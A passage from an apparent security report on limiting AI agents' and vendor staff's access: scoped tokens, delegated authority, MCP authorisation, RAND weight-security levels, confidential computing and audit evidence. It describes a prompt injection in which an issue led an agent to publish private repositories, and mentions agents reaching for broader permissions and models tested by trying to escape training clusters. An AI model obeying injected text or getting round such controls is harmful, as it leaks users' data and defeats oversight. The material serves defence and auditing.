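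If the programmer can access 50 repositories, the token allows roughly 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and 16 × 50 = 800 of them can change something. The task needs only two combinations. GitHub also offers tokens limited to chosen repositories and permissions. A token for reading one repository leaves at most about 24 combinations, none of which can change anything. These counts are approximate because they treat every tool as working on a single repository, but the difference between the two tokens is too large for this to matter.

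Strangers can write issues in a public repository. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in one such issue led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token restricted to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

The narrow token blocks the assistant when the programmer next asks it to fix a failing build, which requires write permission. Asking the user to approve each added permission is a weak check. One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, according to Parkinson and colleagues. A better option is to issue a new token for each task. GitHub already lets an application obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

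Their own proposal, elastic least privilege, goes further. The agent starts with a few permissions and leases others for minutes at a time, paying from a budget that refills slowly. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination of three things: content from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the share of the three that the session has already combined, then

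price per minute = (sum of the weights) / (1 − φ).

Repeated requests further raise the rate at which a session uses its budget. A session with two of the three uses units at triple the rate, and the system refuses the third regardless of budget. Suppose an agent fixing a public program has read outsiders' comments and can publish changes. Holding read and write permission uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or 240 over 20 minutes. In the worked example, an agent that reads first and holds write permission for only six minutes uses 93 units. The example comes from a short simulation with invented settings, and nobody has yet built the system.

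### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than its caller and uses them on the caller's behalf. The sales assistant becomes one if an employee from the northern region asks for a southern contract and gets it through the assistant's service account. The employee hasn't stolen anything or broken into an account.

In an ordinary program, a programmer can add a fixed check before the query. This is harder with an agent, because the model chooses the queries and does not reliably separate instructions from the text it reads. Someone without an account can hide an instruction in a document and wait for the agent to open it. Podala Narasimha (2026) therefore argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that every control should hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent's decisions. An instruction such as "show employees only their own region" fails this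 test because it works only if the model obeys it.

### Giving the agent only the user's authority

The main remedies work best together. For the sales agent, a request could go like this:

1. The agent logs in under an identity of its own, which it shares with no employee or other agent.
2. An intermediary exchanges the employee's token for a narrower one that names both the employee and the agent.
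3. The intermediary keeps the token and sends the request to the database itself, so the agent never sees a credential it could leak.
4. The database checks the permissions of both and returns only what both may read.
5. Network rules allow the agent to connect to the intermediary and the model, and to nothing else.

The fourth step is an intersection. If U is what the user may do, G what the agent may do and T what the task allows, the agent's authority is

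A = U ∩ G ∩ T.

Suppose the employee may read and edit 400 northern contracts, the agent may read all 10,000 contracts but edit none, and the task concerns a customer with three northern contracts. The agent can then read only those three contracts and can't edit them. If an administrator uses the same agent, it doesn't gain administrator rights, because its own permissions, G, still limit it.

A separate identity makes an agent easier to trace and revoke but doesn't reduce its permissions. Passing along the user's authority prevents the northern employee from reading southern contracts, if the database can process a token that names both the user and the agent. Many older systems accept only one account per request, so the intermediary has to apply the employee's limits, and any mistake there exposes every contract.

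An intermediary that holds many credentials is also a concentrated target, as LiteLLM was. Limits in the receiving service reduce this danger because they apply even to someone who bypasses the intermediary with a stolen token. In Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes, the Kubernetes server rejects any agent's request to delete a running program, whichever route it takes.

None of these checks prevents misuse of permissions the employee has. If the employee may read a contract and send mail to outsiders, a hidden instruction could lead the agent to mail the contract to a stranger, and both requests would pass. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. The system can enforce this distinction by blocking outgoing connections or by asking a person to approve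 each outside recipient.

However, a flaw in any service exempted from a block can defeat the block. OpenAI's test environment allowed access to one internal package store, and a flaw in that store was enough to get around the block. Irregular's environment had a simpler problem, a connection that should not have existed.

Agents that pass work to other agents make revocation harder. Suppose the sales agent gives a second agent the job of sending a report on Friday, and the employee loses access on Thursday. If the second agent checks permission only when it accepts the job, it will still send the report. Zhou and Zhang conclude that systems must check again when the action takes effect. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a record of who delegated what to whom, in which each agent can pass on no more authority than it received. The authorisation system checks the record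 for every request, so revoking access on Thursday would stop Friday's report.

A customer can test delegated authority with two employee accounts, one with access to northern contracts and the other with access to southern contracts. If the northern employee asks the agent for a southern contract, the database should refuse the request and log both the employee and the agent. If the agent declines and no request reaches the database, the test shows how the model behaved on that occasion but not whether the database enforces the employee's permissions.

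### The Model Context Protocol and NIST

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Smithery's hosted servers used, bases its authorisation on OAuth. Since mid-2025, its rules have required each token to specify the server it is meant for, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*. This prevents a server that receives an agent's token from using it at another server that follows the rule. Unlike token binding, it doesn't prevent a thief who copies the token from using it at the specified server.

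In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way to request permissions incrementally. An agent can start with read permission, and the server requests more only when the agent tries to write. Auth0 (2026), which sells login software, describes another addition that moves approval from the individual employee to the organisation. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's post on rohitraj.tech, reports that MCP extended this in June 2026 so that a company's identity provider can grant access to all approved servers when an employee logs in. This could prevent a grant like the one at Vercel, where one employee connected an unreviewed tool. But it also gives the employee's agents access to every approved server at login, including those they won't need.

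A major revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), published on 28 July 2026, removed sessions, so each request now carries the details that the two sides previously exchanged at the start of a connection (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The *Playbook* adds that the revision is phasing out the old method of automatic application registration. These changes simplify how a server recognises an application, but they don't help it determine whether a particular task needs write access. Zhou and Zhang describe MCP's permissions as coarse, and Ibrahim and Li note that its version of OAuth handles delegation the same way as the older one.

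In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to AI agents and asked for comments. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements, so a vendor can't meaningfully claim to comply with it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Instruction to prefer least privilege | Tested in simulation by two groups; the effect varies widely between models |
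| Privilege labels on tools | Tested in simulation on eight models |
| Training on privilege | Tested in simulation on three small models |
| Record of delegation between agents | Mathematical proofs, and speed tests on artificial data |
| Podala Narasimha's combined controls for Kubernetes | Design only, with worked attack examples |
| Elastic least privilege | Design only, with an illustrative simulation |
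| Network and account changes at OpenAI and Anthropic | In use, but the August accounts don't measure how often they fail |

These newer designs combine many controls that companies have used for years, such as short-lived tokens, separate service accounts and blocked outgoing connections. These controls work the same way whether a person, a script or a model makes the request. It is still unclear how often the combination stops a hijacked agent and how much legitimate work it blocks. Podala Narasimha proposes measurements of this kind but reports none.

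A vendor can repeat part of Yang and colleagues' experiment on its own product by giving the agent a routine task in a test account, making the ordinary tool fail once, and checking the log to see which permission the agent uses next.

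## RAND's security levels: staff access to model weights and customer data

Granting access one task at a time suits a vendor's staff as well as its AI agents. Staff occasionally have to repair a damaged model file or find out why a customer's assistant gave a wrong answer. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, and later proposals have used its terms.

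### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND drew up the levels after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant staff; a second factor; a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys; logs that nobody can edit |
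| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces; a cap on the number of people; approval by two people; no permanent access |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights; supervision of everyone who enters |

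RAND presented the levels as a rough guide, not a standard, and wrote that nobody could yet reach level 5. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but agreed less on the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The meaning of a vendor's claim to have reached level 4 is therefore less settled than that of a claim to have reached level 2.

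Developers have not always met even the requirements of level 2. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of detailed requirements for RAND's level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for a non-profit task force, not for RAND, and want developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

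In July 2026, RAND added a second scale of security levels, for the research methods behind the models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method can leak in a conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. Its main remedy is to divide knowledge among teams so that few people know all of it. The paper renames the 2024 levels "weight security levels". A developer could reasonably aim for level 4 on the scale for weights and level 2 on the scale for methods.

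RAND's 2026 security guide has a more basic list of controls for model weights. It recommends encryption, role-based access, isolated storage, hashes that reveal tampering, and regular backups, but it sets no security levels and doesn't cap the number of people with access. Each backup is another copy to guard, and the 2024 report warned that a thief needs only one poorly protected copy.

### What developers say they have in place

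Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

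RAND's level 3 covers insiders in general, while Anthropic's level 3 excludes any employee who has access to systems that process weights or can request it. Anthropic's level also excludes state groups that target Anthropic specifically. Requiring a second approver still makes theft harder for an employee with access, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its standard would stop such an employee. When a vendor claims "level 3", a customer should ask whose scale it means and which attackers that level excludes.

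OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs as protections for unreleased weights. Authorised staff use interfaces with rate limits, and the environments that run models restrict outgoing connections by default. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), also from OpenAI, added that the company now disconnects entire training clusters from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get out, to test the barriers.

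Neither company says in these documents how many people can reach its weights or how much data can leave in a day. A customer would learn more from those two numbers than from a longer list of controls, though a developer may fear that disclosing them would also help an attacker. An outside auditor could check the numbers without publishing them.

### Few people, for a short time, with a second approval

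At level 3, RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, no more than 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 copy them. Some experts said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

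The risk grows with the number of accounts, as it does with the Mythos partners. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of having an account stolen in a given year, cutting the number of people with accounts from 500 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one theft from 39% to 2%.

Just-in-time access and two-person approval then limit what a stolen account can do. Suppose an engineer has to repair a damaged model file:

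1. The engineer, who normally has no access to the weights, requests it for that model, gives the reason and confirms with a security key.
2. The system sends the request to a colleague who knows the work.
3. The colleague checks that the repair is genuine and approves it.
4. The system opens access to that one model for two hours.
5. When the time is up, the system ends the session and removes the permission.

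A thief with the engineer's laptop and key would still have to deceive the colleague. But two employees who conspire can defeat the procedure, and a thief who controls two employees' computers could request and approve access overnight. For changes to the code that guards the weights, RAND's level 4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours so that other people can notice and block a malicious change.

Emergency accounts can bypass these controls. Microsoft recommends keeping one in case the normal administrator accounts stop working. These accounts usually have very broad permissions and belong to no particular person. Microsoft suggests splitting the account's credential between two people and monitoring every login. A vendor should be able to say when someone last used its emergency account and who received the alert.

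### Using the weights without copying them

Most staff need the model's answers, or want to train it further, and have no need to see the weights themselves. At level 3, RAND therefore bars even authorised users from reading the file directly. They go through software that performs a few approved operations:

- For ordinary use, the software accepts text and returns text.
- For further training, a researcher sends input to the model and gets back the output of its last layer. The researcher then sends in a measure of the error and gets back how the input contributed to it. The weights stay on the server throughout.
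- For unusual experiments, a researcher can run any code on a sealed server that returns very little data.
- For work that fits none of these, the researcher goes to a room with isolated computers and leaves all electronic devices outside.

The designers have to consider what happens when someone repeats an operation that is harmless on its own. For example, someone could copy an entire model using a function that returns a single weight. One terabyte of weights at 16 bits each contains 500 billion of them, and a program that made a million calls a second could read them all in under six days. Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which permitted operations combine to release the data, and write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

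These interfaces can make research harder. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so they would fail the level 3 test. A developer would have to rebuild the tools or send researchers to the isolated room.

### Monitored administrator sessions

Administrators need broader access than researchers because they maintain the servers. Microsoft recommends separate, tightly managed computers for this work. An administrator who reads email on one computer and manages servers from another is less likely to expose the servers to malicious software from an attachment.

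A monitored session adds a gateway between that computer and the server. The administrator logs in to the gateway, which opens the connection and records each command and the amount of data returned. A program compares the session with the approved task. If an administrator approved to replace a faulty disk starts reading model files, the gateway can end the session and alert the security team. People also review a sample of sessions, because a careful thief may stay within the normal pattern.

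At RAND's security level 4, logs go over a one-way hardware link to a separate network that administrators cannot change, because an administrator who can edit the logs can hide a theft.

### How limits on outgoing data slow a theft

The size of model weights helps the defender. If S is the size of the file and r the rate at which data can leave, a thief needs a time of S/r to copy it. The theft fails if the vendor notices and cuts the connection first:

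S / r > D + R,

where D is again the time until somebody notices and R the time it takes to stop the misuse. One terabyte leaves in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At one gigabyte a day, it takes 1,000 days.

The calculation assumes the thief needs every byte. RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well, and that part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size.

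| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 1,000 days |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 gigabytes | 7 hours | 250 days |
| RAND's cautious assumption | 100 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 100 days |
| A much smaller model | 20 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 20 days |

At a limit of one gigabyte a day, a 100-gigabyte copy would take a hundred days to leak. Nobody noticed the earliest of Anthropic's test incidents for at least 84 days, which would have been long enough to leak most of the copy. The limit therefore needs an alarm. Anthropic uses its limits this way, blocking suspicious traffic when it sees unusual bandwidth use.

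The calculation also leaves out theft that doesn't use the network, such as carrying a terabyte out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. It doesn't cover distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

Limits for individual users can add up to a weak limit overall. In one RAND example, 50 approved researchers each have an account limited to one gigabyte of output a month. Together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. In the same passage, RAND suggests a total of less than 1% a year. The developer has to set the total first and then divide it among the researchers.

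Low output limits are even harder to maintain for a popular public service. If an average answer takes up five kilobytes, one gigabyte a day covers 200,000 answers. A service that gives ten million answers a day sends out 50 gigabytes, enough to hide the theft of one terabyte over 20 days if nobody checks the contents. Some experts RAND consulted considered output limits extremely useful and cheap, while others said they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. The limits look most promising for research and training systems, which have few reasons to send out much data.

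### Customers' data is too small for such limits

Data transfer limits based on the size of model weights do little to protect customer data, which can be much smaller. Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example has 10,000 contracts of 50 kilobytes each. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief could copy all of them in 12 hours.

The same is true of many fine-tuned models, which a vendor has trained further on a customer's examples. The vendor may store only the changes to the original model. If these take up 100 megabytes, someone could copy them out in under two and a half hours. The changes may also reveal something about the customer's examples.

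The security of prompts, files and fine-tuned models therefore depends more on who can open them and who controls the encryption keys. Just-in-time access and two-person approval also work for this data, and the customer can be the second approver.

### Letting the customer approve support access

Suppose the assistant gives the manufacturer a wrong renewal date, and the vendor can't find the cause without seeing the conversation:

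1. A support engineer requests access to that conversation and the contract it used, for four hours.
2. A manager at the vendor checks whether the request is necessary.
3. The manufacturer's administrator receives the request, with the reason and a list of the data, and accepts or refuses. The system treats silence as a refusal.
4. The engineer sees only the listed data, and both companies receive a log of what the engineer opened.

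Microsoft offers this kind of approval for its Azure cloud as Customer Lockbox, and Google Cloud offers it as Access Approval. Both make exceptions, such as some emergencies and legal demands. A customer should ask which exceptions apply and whether it will learn of the access afterwards.

These products control access by the cloud provider's staff. If an AI vendor runs its service on Azure, Customer Lockbox lets the vendor deny access to Microsoft's engineers, but it doesn't let the manufacturer deny access to the vendor's own engineers. The vendor has to build that approval step into its product.

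Customer approval also depends on someone at the customer being available to respond. If a company's assistant fails at night and its only approver is asleep, the repair may have to wait until morning. The company can name a deputy, or approve certain kinds of access in advance for the duration of a serious fault.

### Encryption keys that the customer holds

Encryption with the vendor's own keys did not stop the intruder at Vercel. With customer-held keys, the vendor needs the customer's key service each time:

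1. The vendor encrypts a file with a data key made for that file.
2. The customer's key service encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service.
3. The vendor stores the encrypted file and the encrypted data key together.
4. To read the file, the vendor's software asks the customer's service to decrypt the data key. The service checks the request, logs it and returns the data key.

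If the customer disables the master key, the stored files become unreadable once any data keys still in the vendor's memory expire. The customer's log can also reveal a theft, since a request for 10,000 files at night would look odd. But a customer that loses the master key can't recover the files.

OpenAI offers business customers a version of this called Enterprise Key Management, and the large cloud providers offer similar services. They differ in where the "customer-managed" key sits, which may be in the vendor's own cloud account or in a service that the customer runs elsewhere. Only the second arrangement keeps the master key out of reach of an intruder who controls the vendor's cloud account.

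Neither arrangement hides a prompt while the model processes it. The model needs readable text, so an intruder inside the running service can read prompts as they arrive. The intruder may also be able to request data keys the way the service does.

### Confidential computing and its published weaknesses

Confidential computing tries to close that gap with hardware that hides data from the machine's operator. It usually works in this order:

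1. The processor creates a protected area of memory and encrypts its contents with a key that stays inside the chip.
2. The chip measures the software in that area and signs the result. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version it expects.
4. If they match, it sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.
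5. The model produces an answer inside the protected area, which encrypts it before sending it out.

An administrator can switch the machine off but should not be able to read the prompt. The customer needs the attestation because without it they could be sending data to an ordinary server. The approved software also has to be safe, because the hardware does not stop it from leaking prompts by writing them to a log.

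The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. NVIDIA's recent AI chips now support it, and Microsoft and Google rent out machines that use it. Apple built a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, on its own chips for AI requests that an iPhone can't handle alone.

Physical attacks are the main weakness. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They watched the encrypted traffic and extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, including keys used to sign attestations. The attestation keys also let them undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, so a customer might trust a machine that offered no protection. *Battering RAM*, a 2025 study led from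 KU Leuven in Belgium, broke the protection of some older servers with a device that cost about $50.

The attackers needed both physical access and control of the machine's software. A distant criminal is unlikely to have both, but a dishonest data centre employee might. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator, yet chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. It therefore adds the most protection against remote intruders and ordinary administrators, and it still needs guards, locked racks and inspections.

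Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a break in that processor can weaken the AI chip's security too. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip's security doesn't depend on the main processor. They also want chips that resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. They urge developers to negotiate with chip makers now because such features take years to develop.

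### Slower work, and abuse that nobody can see

The stricter controls slow staff down. If a team needs the weights 40 times a day and waits 15 minutes for each approval, it loses ten working hours a day. Good interfaces reduce these delays by letting staff do most tasks without special access. Anthropic says that its extra code reviews have not slowed its engineers significantly, partly because Claude helps review routine changes.

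The Level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would keep each set of systems with direct access to the weights in a single building. Any transfer above the outgoing limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. They concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres. One idea, which they call speculative, is to exchange training updates once a day by courier.

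If customer data is kept private from the vendor, the vendor may no longer be able to investigate abuse. Anthropic runs some checks after a conversation ends, when a program can take more time than a live filter can. These checks have found ways around the live filters, but Anthropic can run them only as far as its privacy and data retention rules allow. At level 3, RAND also asks developers to look for attempts to copy a model through its answers, by adding up each user's queries over many sessions. A vendor that can't examine any prompts loses part of its protection for the weights.

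Supporters of strict privacy can reply that vendors can limit staff access to prompts to exceptional cases and log it. A program inside the protected area checks every prompt and flags only those that match a known kind of abuse. An investigator then requests that one conversation, a second person approves the request, and the customer receives a record of the access. The vendor can delay sending the record if immediate notice would warn the abuser.

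The reply is convincing for known kinds of abuse, since a program can look for them without showing anyone the rest of the prompts. It is weaker for new kinds, which investigators often discover by comparing many accounts and which a program trained on last year's attacks may miss. The right balance also depends on the customer. A bank whose employees log in under their own names can investigate much of the abuse itself, but someone who opened an account with a stolen card won't investigate their own abuse.

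A vendor that calls staff access to customers' content exceptional should be able to say how often it happened in the past year, why, and who approved it. If it happens several times a day, it is routine, even if every instance is logged.

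## The AI Controls Matrix: turning requirements into evidence a customer can check

A customer who asks how often a vendor's staff open the customer's files needs records to check the answer. The AI Controls Matrix is a public list of security requirements for AI services, with instructions for auditors on how to check each one. The first version appeared in July 2025 with 243 requirements, called controls, in 18 domains. The current instructions for auditing companies that train models are in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The Alliance is a non-profit industry group, and use of the matrix is voluntary.

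### One requirement, different duties

Each control is worded the same for everyone, but the auditing guidelines differ by role. In the sales example, the developer of the rented model is the model provider, the vendor is the application provider, and the manufacturer is the AI customer. An "orchestrated service provider", such as a company that runs an AI gateway for others, may also sit between the model and the application.

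For instance, one control requires an independent assessment at least once a year. An auditor of a model provider looks for outside reports and confirms that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), an auditor of a customer confirms that the customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits and has its own settings assessed. Customers should also write audit requirements into vendor contracts and look for AI tools that employees have adopted without approval.

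The identity and access domain has 18 controls, numbered IAM-01 to IAM-18. These bear most directly on vendors' accounts:

| Control | What it requires | What an auditor of a model provider checks, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| IAM-03 | An inventory of identities and their access | Whether it distinguishes people, service accounts and AI agents |
| IAM-07 | Timely removal of access | Whether the provider disables or rotates service accounts it no longer needs |
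| IAM-10 | Time limits on privileged access | Whether critical operations use short-term tokens |
| IAM-11 | A say for customers in agreed high-risk access | Whether the provider logs approvals and has them independently reviewed |
| IAM-14 | Secure management of credentials | Whether secrets can leak into logs, and whether the provider rotates them |
| IAM-18 | Only the tools an agent needs | Consent for training data, and removal of people's records |

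The control in the last row restricts AI agents, but its guideline for model providers deals with personal data in training. This is probably an editing mistake, and an auditor who followed the guideline literally would never look at an agent's tools. A customer should therefore cite the control's own wording.

None of the 18 controls requires limiting a token to certain IP addresses, the measure that stopped the stolen Drift token at Okta. The closest is IAM-13, which calls for digital certificates or something equally strong for programs. A customer who wants an IP allowlist has to ask for it specifically.

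### Following IAM-07 to its evidence

The full text of IAM-07 is "De-provision or modify identity access in a timely manner." De-provisioning means removing access. Besides checking unused service accounts, an auditor confirms that people lose access when they leave or change roles, that the provider can revoke access to sensitive model files immediately, and that someone has looked into exceptions and delays.

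"Timely" doesn't specify a deadline. A vendor whose policy allows 90 days can leave an account open that long after its project ends and still follow the policy. The customer has to set the deadline, for example 24 hours after a project ends and one hour after a suspected theft.

The guideline for IAM-07 doesn't specify how to collect the evidence. For another control, on software development, the Cloud Security Alliance gives a fuller method that also works here:

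1. The auditor interviews the people responsible and asks who closes a service account when a project ends.
2. The auditor reads the policy and checks that it sets a deadline and names someone to meet it.
3. The auditor gets a complete list of the projects that ended during the year and an export of all active accounts from the cloud platform.
4. For a sample of those projects, the auditor compares the end date with the log entry for the revocation and confirms that the account no longer works.

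An auditor can find accounts the vendor forgot to close only by starting from the ended projects or the platform's export, because the vendor's list of closed accounts leaves them out.

Suppose a pilot project ended on 3 March. The log shows that an engineer disabled its account the next morning, and a test call with the old key fails. An auditor could reasonably accept this as evidence. A ticket marked "done" is weaker evidence, because someone can close a ticket while the key still works.

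Samples have limits too. If a share f of the accounts is still open and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of missing every open one is about

(1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% of the accounts from ended projects are still open, an auditor who samples 25 will miss all the open ones 28% of the time. A single forgotten credential, which was enough for the incident at Klue, is even harder to find. If 400 projects ended and one account stayed open, a sample of 25 has only a 6% chance of including it. A better test for this control is to have a program compare every active account with the list of current projects, then ask the vendor to explain any account that doesn't match one.

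### What else a customer can cite

SOC 2 is the report that customers in the United States request most often. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. According to Salesloft's announcement of one of its own reports, a SOC 2 report contains the auditor's opinion, a description of the system, a statement by the vendor's management and the tests performed. A Type 2 report covers how well the controls worked over a period, which was 12 months in Salesloft's case.

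The AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria and is taking comments through mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. It has also begun to offer SOC 2 together with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits.

NIST has not finished its control overlays for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a set of security controls adapted from a general catalogue to a particular use, with added guidance. NIST plans overlays for AI assistants, single agents, groups of agents, predictive AI and AI developers. By 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning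 models that forecast or classify. NIST (2026) had circulated the outline in January to collect comments for later documents. The new name follows a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. No overlay for assistants or agents exists yet, so vendors can't comply with one.

Binding rules govern how financial firms manage their vendors. New York's Department of Financial Services requires the companies it regulates to have written policies on outside service providers, covering due diligence, periodic assessment, access controls and notice of security incidents. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit. Both sets of rules bind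 the financial firm, which passes the duties to its vendor by contract. EU authorities also directly oversee technology providers that they designate as critical.

| Source | Status in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1 in use | No, unless a contract includes it |
| SOC 2 | In use, with changes to the criteria proposed | No, unless a contract includes it |
| NIST overlays for AI | Concept paper and one outline | No |
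| New York's cybersecurity regulation | In force | Yes, for firms the department regulates |
| DORA | In force | Yes, for EU financial firms and, in part, critical providers |

A manufacturer outside finance can still use the wording of the financial rules. A vendor that already serves banks will have contract terms of this kind.

### Ranking the evidence

Suppose the customer wants to know whether a control works on the accounts that can reach its data. From weakest to strongest, the usual kinds of evidence are:

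| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answer | What the vendor believes or wants to say | Nobody has checked it |
| Certificate | An outsider examined the vendor's security management | It reveals almost nothing about any one account |
| Auditor's report with scope and exceptions | Which controls the auditor tested and which tests failed | The system that matters may be outside the scope |
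| Exported settings | How a system was configured on one day | Someone can change a setting the next day or exempt an account |
| Sample logs | What happened to real accounts | The vendor may choose a flattering sample |
| Live test | The control works while the customer watches | It covers one account at one moment |

The order would be different for judging the vendor's security overall. A good auditor's report covers dozens of controls over a year, far more than a customer could test in an afternoon. It makes sense to use the report for breadth and save live tests for the few credentials that could do the most harm.

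The useful parts of a SOC 2 report come after the opinion, which can be "unqualified", or clean, even if the auditor lists exceptions (tests that a control failed). Customers should check whether the report names the product they buy, when the period it covers ended, and which of the vendor's suppliers the auditor left out. Desai adds that an auditor who helped design the controls deserves less trust, and that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

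A live revocation test takes a few minutes:

1. The vendor creates a test credential of the same type that reaches the customer's data, and uses it successfully. Without this step, a later refusal would prove nothing.
2. The vendor revokes it, and the customer notes the time.
3. A program repeats the request every few seconds until it fails.
4. The customer asks to see the log entries for the revocation and the refused request.

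The delay between steps 2 and 3 is the technical part of R, the time it takes to stop a thief after someone notices the theft. If the credential comes with a refresh token, the test should include an attempt to use that token to renew the credential. The customer can also choose when the test happens, so that the vendor can't have its best engineer waiting.

### What Salesloft could show before its breach

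On 22 July 2025, Salesloft's *Security & Compliance* listed annual SOC 2 Type 2 examinations of both Salesloft and Drift. It also listed certificates for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and ISO 27701, its counterpart for privacy. By then an intruder had spent months in Salesloft's GitHub account, and the thefts from customers began 17 days later.

On the same page, Salesloft wrote that single sign-on with a second factor controlled access to its own systems. *Commitment to Customer Security* (BrynjaHill, 2025), an October post by a Salesloft community manager, announced that the company had removed ways to bypass single sign-on and reach its source code, including personal access tokens. The July description therefore left out an important gap in the company's access controls. Salesloft also said in July that it automatically scanned its source code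 for vulnerabilities, but the clean-up after the breach still turned up secrets in the code.

Drift had also once told customers that they did not need to send it a survey, because its answers to a yes-or-no questionnaire were available in a public registry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Drift* (2019) shows that Drift last renewed the questionnaire on 8 March 2022, more than three years before the breach.

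| Evidence | Available before the breach? | Would it have revealed the tokens or the stored secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Yes, from 2022 | Very unlikely |
| ISO certificates | Yes | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Yes, to customers | Only if the auditor tested access to GitHub and recorded an exception |
| Exported GitHub settings | No sign that customers received any | Yes for the tokens, since the settings show whether GitHub accepts them |
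| Sample GitHub logs | No sign that customers received any | Probably, if the sample included token use |
| Live test | No sign that customers saw one | Yes for the tokens, if the test tried to get around single sign-on |

The SOC 2 reports are not public, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them notes a useful exception. But a SOC 2 examination does not require the auditor to list every token that gives access to the source code, and a vendor with many such tokens can still receive a clean opinion. Stored secrets are harder to find than tokens with any of this evidence. The best document would have been the report from a recent scan of the code and pipeline settings for passwords and keys, with the date someone replaced each one it found.

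A suitable live test would have been to block a test employee's single sign-on account and then try to download code with that employee's personal access token. A successful download would have shown the customer the gap. In 2025, few buyers of a website chatbot would have thought to ask about GitHub, but the more general question of which credentials still work when single sign-on is switched off would have led them to it.

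The Salesloft breach supports the ranking, but it is only one case, seen with hindsight. Finding the tokens might not have prevented the breach, since nobody has explained how the intruder first got in. Clari, which now shares a trust page with Salesloft, has since commissioned a separate assessment of its authentication and authorisation controls and offers the result to customers. This assessment is more useful than another general certificate because it covers the kind of failure that occurred at Drift.

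### The audits promised for December 2026

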